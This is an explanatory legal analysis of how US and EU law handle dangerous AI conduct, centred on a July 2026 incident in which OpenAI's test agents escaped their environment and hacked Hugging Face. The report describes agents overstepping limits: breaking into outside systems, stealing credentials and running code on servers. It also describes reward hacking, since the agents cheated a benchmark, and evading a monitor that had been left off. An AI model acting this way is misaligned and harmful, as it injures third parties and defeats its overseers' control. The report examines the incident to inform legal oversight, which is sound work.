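# Dangerous but Lawful AI Conduct: Whether Law Falls Behind, and How Legislatures Respond

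## The question, and the July 2026 incident that tested it

In July 2026, AI agents being tested by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model and other tools to carry out a task with little human direction. OpenAI's staff were testing the agents' hacking ability in an isolated environment, but the containment failed and the agents attacked Hugging Face, which had no part in the test.

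Lawyers and officials then had to work out which parts of this were illegal and whom OpenAI had to tell, neither of which was obvious. An AI developer can do something dangerous, or let it happen, without breaking any rule, and can often keep it private. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that try to address this, the European Union has its AI Act, and members of Congress have introduced bills. Experts disagree about whether such laws can keep up with the technology.

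### The intrusion

OpenAI was testing the upper limit of its models' hacking ability. In a statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had reduced the models' usual refusals and run them without the filters that block high-risk hacking in its public products. The tasks came from ExploitGym, a benchmark (a fixed set of problems for scoring models) in which a model must exploit software to retrieve a hidden answer. Once the agents had internet access, they inferred that Hugging Face might store solutions to the benchmark and broke in to get them so they could cheat. The break-in was the most serious AI security incident on public record up to then.

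OpenAI named two of the models involved. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model released that same month. The other was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release and later identified as the main driver of the attack.

In a technical timeline of 27 July, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 separate actions by the attacker between 9 and 13 July. The agents spent roughly two and a half of those days inside Hugging Face's infrastructure, which is why accounts of the attack's length differ. No human directed the individual steps. The figure of about 700 agents is an allegation by California's attorney general in a complaint filed in November, as summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

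The agents gained extensive access to Hugging Face's systems but took rather little data. The company's first public account, *Security incident disclosure* (Hugging Face, 2026), reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials (passwords and keys used by the company's services). Staff were still checking whether the agents had reached customers' data. By the end of July, they had concluded that the only customer content involved was benchmark solutions in five datasets, along with some operational records of search queries. But the agents had also run their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, taken full control of one, and obtained credentials for the company's internal messaging. Outside Hugging Face, they got into four accounts on four other online services. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026)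 reported that they had also used a system belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs as a base for the main attack.

The difference between the access gained and what was taken matters for the law. Under a statute that measures severity by injuries or dollars lost, this incident would be minor. The access is much more important for judging how bad the next incident could be.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion first. Its staff contained it, reported it to law enforcement and announced it publicly on 16 July, all without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI's first statement mentioned that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally, which is true but leaves out the order of events. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, gives the dates. A security alert went off inside OpenAI on 19 July, six days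 after the attack had ended and three days after Hugging Face's announcement. Staff connected the two on 20 July, and OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July.

In late May, a team at OpenAI had already seen an agent reach the internet against the rules of its environment, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp what that meant. OpenAI later concluded that a monitoring system it already used on other work, but had not switched on for these tests, would have alerted its staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

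The July incident raises the questions of what was illegal and who had to be told. These are separate questions, because a reporting duty can cover events that break no law, and plenty of illegal conduct carries no duty to report it.

### Where a rule could come from

A statute is a law that a legislature passes. A regulation is a binding rule that a government agency writes under power that a statute gives it. Common law is the body of rules that judges have built up by deciding cases. It still governs much of what people owe one another in the United States. It includes negligence law, under which someone whose carelessness injures another person has to pay for the harm.

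Breaking a rule can lead to criminal liability, civil liability or both. In a criminal case the government prosecutes, must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and can ask for prison. It usually also has to prove the defendant's state of mind, such as an intent to do the act or a decision to ignore a known, serious risk. In a civil case the plaintiff may be a private person or a government, and normally needs to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. Carelessness is often enough for civil liability, and some civil rules require no fault at all. A defendant who loses has to pay money or obey a court order.

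The United States has no general federal AI statute. In *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Merken and Scarcella (2026) found no single federal law aimed at developers of highly capable AI, and no broad duty on them to disclose dangerous behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. Laws on other subjects apply in some cases. Publicly traded companies must disclose cybersecurity incidents that matter to investors, every state has a law on personal data breaches, and the Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies that mislead consumers about safety.

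The states have legislated first. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all apply to frontier models, roughly the most capable models and the most expensive to train. The statutes define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) computing operations, and a company that trains one is a frontier developer.

Much of the argument about these laws concerns internal use, meaning a developer's use or testing of a model inside the company, before or without public release. Older approaches to product safety start when a product reaches customers. The July incident happened before that point, and the research prototype involved was never going to be released. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, expect such incidents before release to become more common. Developers will tend to be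 the first and most skilled users of their own models, and the models they keep inside will mostly be stronger than the ones they sell. They may also run these internal models with fewer safeguards, particularly when testing how much a model can do. Such testing is hard to write rules for because it can be both risky and useful for safety, as it was when OpenAI removed the safeguards to learn how dangerous its models were.

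### Three ways for the law to miss

In this report, a legal gap is a case in which dangerous conduct breaks no rule. Such a gap can arise in three ways, and the July incident is relevant to each.

No general federal rule requires a developer to tell anyone when its testers discover that a new model can break into well-defended networks, if nothing has yet gone wrong. Merken and Scarcella write that the company may have no clear obligation to disclose such a finding unless there is a data breach, an effect on investors, harm to consumers or an industry-specific rule. What OpenAI saw in late May, before anyone outside the company had been harmed, is close to this situation. Developers may be able to keep a large amount private. According to California's complaint, as Xinhua reported it, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing,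 and had made 27 of them public.

In other cases a rule exists, but the facts don't meet one of its requirements. The federal anti-hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, punishes whoever "intentionally" accesses a computer without authorization. For KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, a reporter asked Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, to imagine a foreign state deliberately doing what OpenAI's agents did. Chaudhry said that would likely be a criminal violation of the Act and would eventually lead to an indictment or sanctions. The real incident involved the same servers, stolen credentials and database, but it seems nobody meant to break into Hugging Face, since OpenAI's staff had told the models to hack the test.

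OpenAI published fragments of the text that the agents generated while working, including one that an agent wrote during the attack: "This is arguably unauthorized." If a human intruder had written that, it would be strong evidence of guilty knowledge. But software cannot be a criminal defendant, and it is far from clear that a court would attribute an agent's "knowledge" to the company running it. Merken and Scarcella note that the Justice Department could instead argue that a developer recklessly or knowingly allowed the misconduct, and the late-May sighting would presumably be part of that argument. This gap is therefore contested. Whether the mental element is missing depends on what particular people at OpenAI knew and which state of mind the statute requires.

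A law can also impose a duty that doesn't cover the event. All three state laws require frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident", and they define the term identically. Arnold and Llerena point out that three of the four categories in the definition require harm that has already happened, ranging from bodily injury up to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over a billion dollars in damage. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and the financial damage was limited, so those three categories don't apply. The remaining dispute is whether the fourth, which covers models that deceive their developers, required OpenAI to report.

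The three problems need different fixes. Where no rule exists, someone has to decide whether the conduct should be illegal or merely reportable, and then write the rule. A missing mental element is harder to fix. Legislators could make recklessness or negligence sufficient, but that would also catch researchers who run risky tests to make models safer. A threshold is the easiest to change, at least on paper, because legislators can lower the number or let an agency lower it. Doing so would bring in more reports of events that turn out not to matter.

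One event can also fall into more than one gap, or into a gap in one law while another clearly covers it. When someone calls the Hugging Face intrusion "legal", it helps to ask which law they mean.

### Why a new law cannot reach back

A legislature that finds a gap in its criminal law can close it only for future conduct. Under the legality principle, often cited as *nullum crimen sine lege* ("no crime without law"), the state may punish a person only under a law that already prohibited the act when the person did it. The US Constitution bars both Congress and the states from passing ex post facto laws, which are retroactive criminal laws. Justice Samuel Chase gave the standard description of these laws in *Calder v. Bull*, a 1798 Supreme Court case. They include laws that make a crime of an act that was innocent when done and laws that increase the punishment for a crime after it was committed.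 European human rights law contains the same principle.

Retroactive criminal laws are banned because people need to be able to find out what is forbidden before they act, and because a legislature that could criminalise past conduct could use that power to target particular people. If Congress made it a crime in 2027 to test hacking models without adequate containment, prosecutors could not use the new statute against anyone for conduct in July 2026.

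Federal judges cannot fill this gap by creating crimes either. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Hudson and Goodwin* (1812) that federal courts have no power to create common-law crimes. Courts also may not convict people by stretching an old statute in a way nobody could have foreseen. In *Bouie v. City of Columbia* (1964), the Court threw out the trespass convictions of two Black students who had sat in at a drugstore lunch counter. The South Carolina statute banned entering land after a warning to keep out, but after the sit-in the state's courts read it to cover people who entered freely and then refused to leave. The parallel with computers is inexact, but the defense would probably cite *Bouie* if a prosecutor argued that "intentional access" includes access that no human intended.

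The limits on retroactive civil laws are looser. Congress can make a civil law retroactive if it says so clearly, although courts otherwise presume that it did not intend to. The ex post facto ban applies only if a nominally civil penalty amounts to punishment. A legislature cannot make a company guilty of a crime for failing to report something in July that it had no duty to report then. It could, however, require developers to disclose what they know about past incidents, because the disclosure would take place after the law took effect.

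In practice, existing law therefore has to handle the first case of any new danger. In August 2026, 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI that it "may have violated State and federal law" (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*, 2026). California sued in November, and its attorney general relied on public nuisance (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The state had written this common-law wrong into its code in the nineteenth century.

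## Does law fall behind AI? The argument and its critics

The claim that law cannot keep up with AI usually rests on an argument like this:

1. AI capabilities change quickly.
2. Legislatures, agencies and courts change the law slowly.
3. Legal categories keep the shape they had when somebody wrote them.
4. So some dangerous conduct involving AI falls outside every category.

The pacing problem is the mismatch of speeds in the first two steps. It is real, but it does not by itself establish the conclusion. Fast technology and slow lawmaking leave a gap only when a new capability lets people do something that the old legal categories miss, and many new capabilities don't. For example, using an AI agent to steal is still theft. Legal categories also vary in how fixed they are. The threshold of 10^26 computing operations stays the same until a legislature or agency changes it, whereas courts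 decide what "reasonable care" requires in each new case. Much of the disagreement is about which kind of category will apply to the dangerous conduct.

### Where the argument comes from

An early version of the argument that law falls behind technology appears in David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), which Adam Thierer discusses on the policy blog Technology Liberation Front. Collingridge argued that nobody can predict a young technology's effects on society, so nobody knows what to control. By the time the effects are obvious, businesses and daily habits depend on the technology, and controlling it has become slow and expensive.

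Thierer regards the Collingridge dilemma as more or less the pacing problem restated, with more attention to social habits and a hint that governments should step in early. But a legislature that could pass laws overnight would have no pacing problem and still face the Collingridge dilemma, because it wouldn't know what laws to write in a technology's early years.

Marchant (2011) set out the pacing problem in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, arguing that technology is speeding up while the institutions that could oversee it are, if anything, slowing down. Legislatures are often deadlocked and court cases take years. Regulation has "ossified", meaning that agencies must get through so many analyses, reviews and lawsuits that they avoid writing or changing rules. As a result, Marchant argued, outdated rules govern some problems and others have no meaningful oversight.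 The July incident has elements of both, since the anti-hacking statute dates from 1986 and there is no general federal duty to report what OpenAI's staff saw in late May.

The idea that legal categories stay fixed while the world changes has a separate source. In *Does Technology Require New Law?*, Friedman (2001) listed three ways technology affects law: it changes the cost of breaking or enforcing a rule, the facts that justified the rule, and the facts that lawmakers took for granted. The third kind of change can make a legal category obsolete or even meaningless.

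### Four kinds of mismatch

The Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses objects that people complain about law failing to "keep up" without defining what that would mean. Bennett Moses (2003) pointed out in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change* that all conduct is already subject to law. Killing someone, for example, is murder whether the killer uses bare hands or a newly designed device. Bennett Moses (2007) added in *Recurring Dilemmas* that the image of a race is misleading because it assumes that the progress of law and technology can be measured on a single scale. The 2007 article instead describes four kinds of legal problem that new technology tends to cause.

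A technology may need its own law, as cars needed traffic rules. For AI, the obvious candidate is a duty to disclose that tests have found a dangerous ability, which the law currently lacks. Judges would struggle to extend an older rule to cover this, because the finding itself injures nobody.

New technology can also make it unclear how an existing rule applies. Before in vitro fertilisation, the woman who gave birth to a child was also its genetic mother, so a rule giving custody to the "mother" needed no explanation. Afterwards they could be different women. The word "intentionally" in the anti-hacking statute became unclear in the same way in July. Bennett Moses thinks this kind of uncertainty is worse than the ordinary kind. A careful drafter can settle in advance whether a bicycle counts as a vehicle, but cannot do that for something nobody has imagined yet.

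A rule can also be clear but cover too much or too little. Bennett Moses imagines a ban on vehicles in a park, meant to keep it quiet and clean. The ban would keep out a silent car that bounces harmlessly off people but let in a noisy craft that hovers overhead. The European Union came close to passing an AI rule that was too narrow. Tekla Emborg, in Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023), recalls that the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act dealt only with systems designed for specific purposes and did not define general-purpose AI. ChatGPT then reached 100 million users in two months, and in December 2023 negotiators were still arguing over how the Act should cover such models.

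A rule can also come to cover too much. In *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, Dickinson and Frazier (2025) argue that this will happen to thresholds based on computing power. Legislators meant these thresholds to catch only the largest models, but ordinary models will pass them too as developers train with more computation.

The remaining kind of problem Bennett Moses identifies is the obsolete rule, whose justification no longer holds. English law once held that a landowner owned the air above the land up to the heavens. This caused no problems until people began to fly. In 1815 a judge noted that a balloonist would be trespassing on every field below, and courts later restricted the rule. Computing thresholds might also become obsolete. They rest on the premise that danger rises with the amount of computation used in training, which Dickinson and Frazier doubt. If developers learn to get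 the same dangerous abilities from far less computation, the threshold will stay in the statute after the reason for it has gone. That is still a prediction, and the clear examples of obsolete rules mostly come from older technologies.

Only some of the four kinds leave dangerous conduct lawful. A missing law and a rule that is too narrow both do. An unclear rule may, depending on what a court decides. A rule that is too broad instead restricts people who are doing nothing dangerous. Showing that a statute is out of date may therefore make a case for repealing it.

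### Comparing the speeds

Most figures on how fast AI is improving come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Its main measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The best models had a horizon of about one hour in March 2025. According to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours by November 2026, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

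California's SB 53 is a fair comparison because it was quick. A state senator introduced it on 7 January 2025, and it took effect about 12 months later, on 1 January 2026. The EU took more than two years just to get from proposing the AI Act to a political agreement.

At one doubling every 3.6 months, the length of tasks that models can do grows about tenfold in 12 months (12 / 3.6 = 3.3 doublings, and 2^3.3 is about 10). The two endpoints imply a slower rate. Going from 1 hour to 27 in 20 months takes about 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months on average. At that rate, 12 months gives about 2.9 doublings, or roughly sevenfold growth. If either rate held through 2025, the tasks that models could do became about seven to ten times longer between SB 53's introduction and its entry into force.

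The two rates don't fit together well. Starting from one hour in March 2025, a doubling every 3.6 months would have given a horizon of about 47 hours by November 2026, well above 27. A fitted trend need not pass through any two chosen points, but METR also changed the tasks it used. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. They were therefore poorly suited to measuring a 27-hour horizon. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a revision that added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. The November update again added longer tasks, along with more open-ended ones.

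It is also unclear how far the growth extends beyond tasks whose answers a computer can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a speed-up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can train models by automatically rewarding correct answers. In METR's November tests, models did worse on work that needed judgment. When asked to design new AI evaluations, for instance, they produced nothing that METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hacking results can be checked automatically, as programming results can, because a break-in either succeeds or fails. So the fast growth may well apply to hacking, the capability that mattered in July, even if it is weak evidence of growth in other capabilities.

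None of this shows that any law has failed, because a tenfold increase in capability does not by itself make a legal category unworkable. A company that owes its neighbours reasonable care owes it whether its agents can work for one hour or 27, and SB 53 covers any model above its computing threshold, whatever the model's time horizon. A category can also fail with very little growth in capability. The EU's 2021 proposal ran into trouble because a different kind of product became popular.

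The comparison does support the more modest claim that much of what legislators knew about AI when they introduced the bill was out of date by the time it took effect. This is more relevant to Collingridge's worry that legislators write laws in ignorance than to the claim that legal categories break down.

### The case for general law and for waiting

Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future*, a 2026 law review article, argues that if legislators must write in ignorance, perhaps they should write less. Its main claim is that the most useful law for governing AI is the old, general rules on negligence, defective products, fraud, property and contract that judges have developed over centuries. Joshua Fairfield's book *Runaway Technology* takes a similar view of law's abilities. "Law can keep up," Fairfield writes, because the purpose of law is to regulate how people behave as technology changes.

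Dickinson argues that a wrong consists in what one person does to another, and that the tool rarely matters. Liability for defamation depends on whether someone published a false and damaging statement and was at fault in doing so. It has never depended on who wrote the words, so someone can be liable even when a chatbot invents a crime and attributes it to a real person. Dickinson cites a 1983 Georgia case about a phone book that misprinted a repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". A court could find the publisher liable even though nobody had meant to say that. When nobody can trace an accident to a particular human mistake, courts have ways to ease the burden of proof.

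One argument against special statutes is the knowledge problem, which Dickinson takes from Friedrich Hayek. To write a good rule for self-driving cars, a legislator would need to understand sensors and software, how much risk different people will accept, how they drive, and what the roads are like in each town. Nobody knows all of this, and some of the knowledge doesn't exist until people have to make a choice. Dickinson points out that after a century of study, scientists still disagree about whether moderate drinking is good or bad for people. Legislators are unlikely to understand generative AI any better.

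Another part is regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the rules meant to restrain it. Big companies care far more about the details of an AI law than any voter does, and they employ the people who understand the technology. Dickinson's example is California's 2018 consumer privacy law, which legislators passed in a hurry to head off a ballot initiative. They relied partly on language from lobbyists, and the law's vague definitions suited the largest firms. Those firms could also afford compliance more easily than their smaller competitors. Dickinson grants that the law still gave users more rights.

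Mistakes in legislation are also hard to undo. Dickinson and Frazier call statutes "sticky" because businesses plan around them and some come to depend on them. They cite a California rule on the flammability of furniture fabric, which became in effect a national standard and brought into homes chemicals that later turned out to be potentially toxic.

Dickinson offers the history of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act as a warning. In 1986 Congress was worried about skilled hackers getting into government and financial systems. A 1996 amendment extended the Act to almost any computer connected to the internet. Once every office worker had such a computer, prosecutors could argue that breaking an employer's policy on computer use was a federal crime. The Supreme Court did not reject that reading until 2021, in *Van Buren v. United States*. In the meantime, the Act gave officials wide discretion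 over whom to pursue, and Dickinson expects new AI laws to do the same.

*Law Proofing the Future* proposes instead that innovation go ahead by default and that courts deal with injuries as they arise. It argues that new law should be "rare, modest, and general." Dickinson and Frazier answer the complaint that courts are slow by arguing that slowness can be a virtue when the alternative is to lock in a mistake. They add that lawsuits bring out facts no legislator could have anticipated.

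Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, uses an idea from finance to reach a similar conclusion. A company that can delay an investment until it knows more has a valuable choice, called a real option, and so does a regulator who has not yet acted. On this view, the regulator should compare regulating now with regulating later, when better information is available.

An example with invented numbers shows when waiting is better than acting now. Suppose legislators think a danger has a 50% chance of being real. A rule adopted now would benefit society by 100 if the danger is real and harm it by 40 if it isn't, so acting now is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 40 = 30 on average. If they instead wait a year, learn the truth, and legislate only if the danger is real, they avoid the harm of an unnecessary rule. But if the danger is real, people suffer a year of harm, h, that the rule would have prevented.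 Waiting is therefore worth 0.5 × (100 − h) on average, which is more than 30 as long as h is below 40.

The argument for waiting depends on two assumptions. The first is that the wrong rule would be hard to undo, because a legislature that could easily repeal it would lose little by acting early. The second is that legislators would learn something during the year of waiting. If they don't, they face the same uncertain choice a year later, and people may have suffered the harm for nothing.

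The historical evidence for this argument is more mixed than Dickinson suggests. Some of the early elevator laws in *Law Proofing the Future* were silly, such as Minnesota's requirement for licensed elevator operators only in cities of more than 50,000 people. But the article's notes also mention statutes requiring safety clutches and automatic doors, which look sensible now. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also complicates the argument, because its wording was broad, much like the general standards Dickinson prefers, and courts took decades to work out what it meant. The history is good evidence that a statute can age badly, but weaker evidence that general wording prevents this.

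### What courts and waiting cannot do

Courts decide disputes that somebody brings to them, usually after an injury. Dickinson recommends this, writing that legal responses should come "after the harm, not before the idea." The threat of a lawsuit has some effect in advance, since a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. But that works only if the company expects its victims to find out who hurt them and prove it. Hugging Face learned who was responsible only because OpenAI told it, and in late May there was no victim who could have sued for damages.

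Compensation also has limits. It requires a surviving plaintiff, or at least surviving relatives, and a defendant who can pay. Both conditions would be harder to meet in the catastrophes SB 53 addresses, and the worst scenarios people worry about are much larger than the statute's minimum. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), from a panel of experts that California's governor had asked for advice, warned that powerful AI without proper safeguards could cause severe and in some cases irreversible harm, while noting that experts disagree about how likely this is.

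Irreversible harm is a problem for Dickinson's examples in particular. Judges could work out the law of elevators case by case because elevator accidents happened one at a time. Each was terrible for the people inside, but society could learn from it. In the numerical example, a catastrophe would make h much bigger than 40, and waiting would then be a bad choice.

Dickinson would presumably reply that people also predicted disaster from printing presses, novels and comic books, and that a big enough imagined harm can justify any rule. That is a fair point, and history cannot settle the matter. The two sides disagree about how likely a large, irreversible harm is to arrive before courts can learn from smaller ones. The July incident raises that probability somewhat, but it also gave everyone a chance to learn from a fairly small harm, as Dickinson would expect.

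Outsiders also often lack the information to judge. Waiting makes sense if legislators learn something in the meantime, but a few companies hold much of the information they need. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, a leading AI developer. METR had a high level of access and could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could help other developers go faster. That may be reasonable, but readers still cannot check the conclusions.

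This also weakens the argument from Hayek. Hayek was writing about knowledge scattered among millions of people, which no central authority could collect. By contrast, a single company holds the results of a test for dangerous hacking ability, and a legislature can require the company to hand them over. Hayek's argument applies better to other questions, such as whether a particular safeguard's benefits outweigh the loss to people who would have used the product.

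Doing nothing is not neutral either. Bommasani and colleagues stress that early decisions about a technology's design and governance tend to last, citing the early internet. Dickinson worries that a bad statute will become entrenched, but so can a bad industry practice, which was the second half of Collingridge's dilemma.

### The evidence dilemma

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on implementing SB 53, describes an evidence dilemma. AI changes so quickly that a government that acts early may entrench policies that don't work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. This resembles Collingridge's dilemma, but Collingridge treated early ignorance as unavoidable, whereas legislators can reduce some of the ignorance about AI by law.

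The proposed solution is to start with laws that produce information. Bommasani and colleagues had recommended this in June 2025, calling it evidence-generating policy. They wanted developers to publish more about their systems, outsiders to test those systems, and governments to collect reports when things go wrong. They also argued that evidence should include simulations, modelling and deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave, so that policymakers don't have to wait for people to get hurt. According to Ziosi and colleagues, SB 53 follows this approach. It lets companies decide how to manage risk, requires them to disclose what they do, and gives government bodies a role in checking their claims.

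A reporting law addresses much of the case for waiting, because it gives legislators a reason to expect that they will know more next year. A mistaken one should also do less harm than a mistaken ban or technical standard, since a useless disclosure duty wastes paper and staff time but doesn't keep a product off the market. Reporting laws are meant for detection, which even Rinehart, who wants states to hold off, calls "more important than prevention" for existential risks.

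The critics still have two good objections. A disclosure law must define who has to disclose, so SB 53 relies on the kind of computing threshold that Dickinson and Frazier expect to become outdated. They also warn that disclosure rules create only the appearance of oversight if nobody in government has the expertise to evaluate the disclosures. They cite the environmental impact statements that federal agencies must prepare. These can cost $250,000 to $2 million each, but government auditors found little information on whether the process is worth it.

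Information also has to arrive in time, and the people who receive it have to understand it. If OpenAI had told a state office in late May what its staff had just seen, the office would have had about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began. The warning would have helped only if someone in the office had understood what it meant, and some of OpenAI's own staff had not.

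## How far existing law reaches

Stanciuc reported in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (2026) that the White House wants lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe. Dickinson recommends a similar approach, which can work only if general law covers conduct like the July intrusion. The main difficulty is that, as far as the public record shows, nobody at OpenAI knew the agents were inside Hugging Face until days after the attack had ended. This makes it hard to apply laws that require knowledge or intent. Laws that require neither tend to require something else, usually an injury.

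### The federal hacking statute

The offense in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act that best fits the July facts requires that a person intentionally access a computer, do so without authorization or exceed it, and obtain information as a result. A prosecutor would have little trouble showing that the access was unauthorized and yielded information, because Hugging Face had not given anyone permission to log in with stolen credentials and the agents obtained benchmark solutions. Intent would be harder to prove. The Act mentions recklessness only in connection with damage, and even then the break-in itself must be intentional.

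In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. He wanted it to spread quietly, but it copied itself much faster than he had planned and crashed computers around the country. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a federal appeals court upheld his conviction, holding that prosecutors had to prove he intended the unauthorized access but not that he intended to cause damage. The precedent helps OpenAI more than it hurts, because Morris built the worm to get into other people's computers, whereas OpenAI's staff were trying to keep their agents in, even if they did it badly.

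The Justice Department's charging policy, quoted in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew at the time what made the access unauthorized. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the department's computer crime section, told Johnson, "I would not be looking at a CFAA charge." Prosecutors had filed no criminal charges by mid-October, according to *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026).

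Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, expressed the opposite intuition at a Senate hearing on 30 September. He suggested that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports on the incident, they would read "like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt."

But the law doesn't yet allow that substitution. A company commits crimes through people, and courts hold it responsible for what employees do on the job if they act at least partly for its benefit. Some courts will also add together what different employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court let a jury do this in the case of a bank that had failed to report large cash withdrawals. A prosecutor could use this approach to combine what one OpenAI team saw in late May with what another team dealt with in early July. That would show that the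 company knew a good deal about a leaky test environment, but it wouldn't show any intent to enter Hugging Face.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, thinks this argument is getting harder for developers to make. Kajunju told Johnson that only the company in the first incident could say it hadn't known its agents might act this way. That point gets stronger with each incident, so it is weaker for the July incident than for later ones. Even now, knowing that agents sometimes escape is different from knowing that a particular test will send them into a particular company's servers. But criminal law often treats people as knowing a result if they are practically certain of it, so a developer whose agents escaped often enough might eventually meet that standard.

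Hugging Face could sue under the Act too. A victim can bring a civil claim if it has lost at least $5,000 within a year, and investigating the intrusion probably cost more than that. But the victim must prove the same offense, including the intent. Congress also barred civil claims under the Act for negligent design of software, a category that roughly fits a badly built test environment.

### The bill to extend it

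Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced a bill that would make operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, as Graham reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (2026). According to the fullest public summary, 葉's Chinese-language article *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (2026), the bill, called the AI Agent Accountability Act, would add separate tests for operators and developers to the federal hacking statute.

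An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent was capable of hacking, and it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases, including for attempts and conspiracies.

OpenAI was both operator and developer in July. The developer test would almost eliminate the problem of intent, because OpenAI was running a benchmark that measures hacking and clearly knew what its agents could do. The case would then be about whether the safeguards were reasonable, and the prosecution would presumably start with the monitoring system that OpenAI had left off.

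The operator test is harder to apply. As summarised, it combines two states of mind that criminal law usually keeps separate, and "recklessly" could describe either the operator's conduct or the agent's. The exact statutory wording will matter a lot, because if the word describes the agent's conduct, a court would have to decide what it means for software to be reckless.

The developer test also has drawbacks. "Should have known" is the language of negligence, and criminal law seldom sends people to prison for negligence unless somebody has died, yet Murphy has said that executives could face prison if their products cause damage. The knowledge requirement would also exclude almost nobody in the security industry, since a company that sells agents for testing its customers' defenses knows that the agents can hack. Liability would therefore depend on the meaning of "reasonable safeguards",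 which courts would have to work out in criminal cases. Dickinson makes much the same complaint about the original Act. Bailey has a different reason for doubting that an amendment would help: laws like this one are supposed to be technology neutral.

### California's hacking statute and the autonomy defense

Section 502 of California's Penal Code is broader than the federal Act in two ways. It applies to anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer "or causes" somebody or something else to access it, which fits a company whose software broke in. It also requires only that the defendant act "knowingly", which in the Penal Code means being aware of the relevant facts, even without knowing that the act is illegal.

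On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that it violated section 502. LASST alleges that OpenAI accessed Hugging Face's systems or caused them to be accessed, took or used data, and introduced a "computer contaminant", the statute's term for malicious code. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes the suit in detail.

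LASST seeks to prove knowledge in two ways. It alleges that the agents themselves "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face, and that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

The claim about the agents relies on text they generated, in which some described their own conduct as out of scope and unethical. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American common law, counts against attributing that knowledge to OpenAI, because it treats a computer program as an instrument of its user that cannot legally be an agent. Singapore's highest court considered a similar question in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), where trading software had made deals at absurd prices. The court looked to what the programmer knew when writing the program. That approach worked because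 the software always responded to the same input in the same way, which OpenAI's agents do not.

The claim about employees is more conventional. The Supreme Court explained in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011) that willful blindness requires a person to believe there is a high probability that a fact is true and to take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. LASST's timeline offers some support for the claim. LASST alleges that agents used a flaw in Artifactory, an internal software tool, to reach the internet by 26 May, and seized administrator control of the tool on 26 June. OpenAI took the compromised installation offline on 5 July and resumed the tests two days later.

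This looks more like carelessness than deliberate avoidance. People who take a compromised system offline have at least tried to deal with the problem and may have thought they had fixed it. Internal messages could show otherwise, and a lawsuit is one way to get them.

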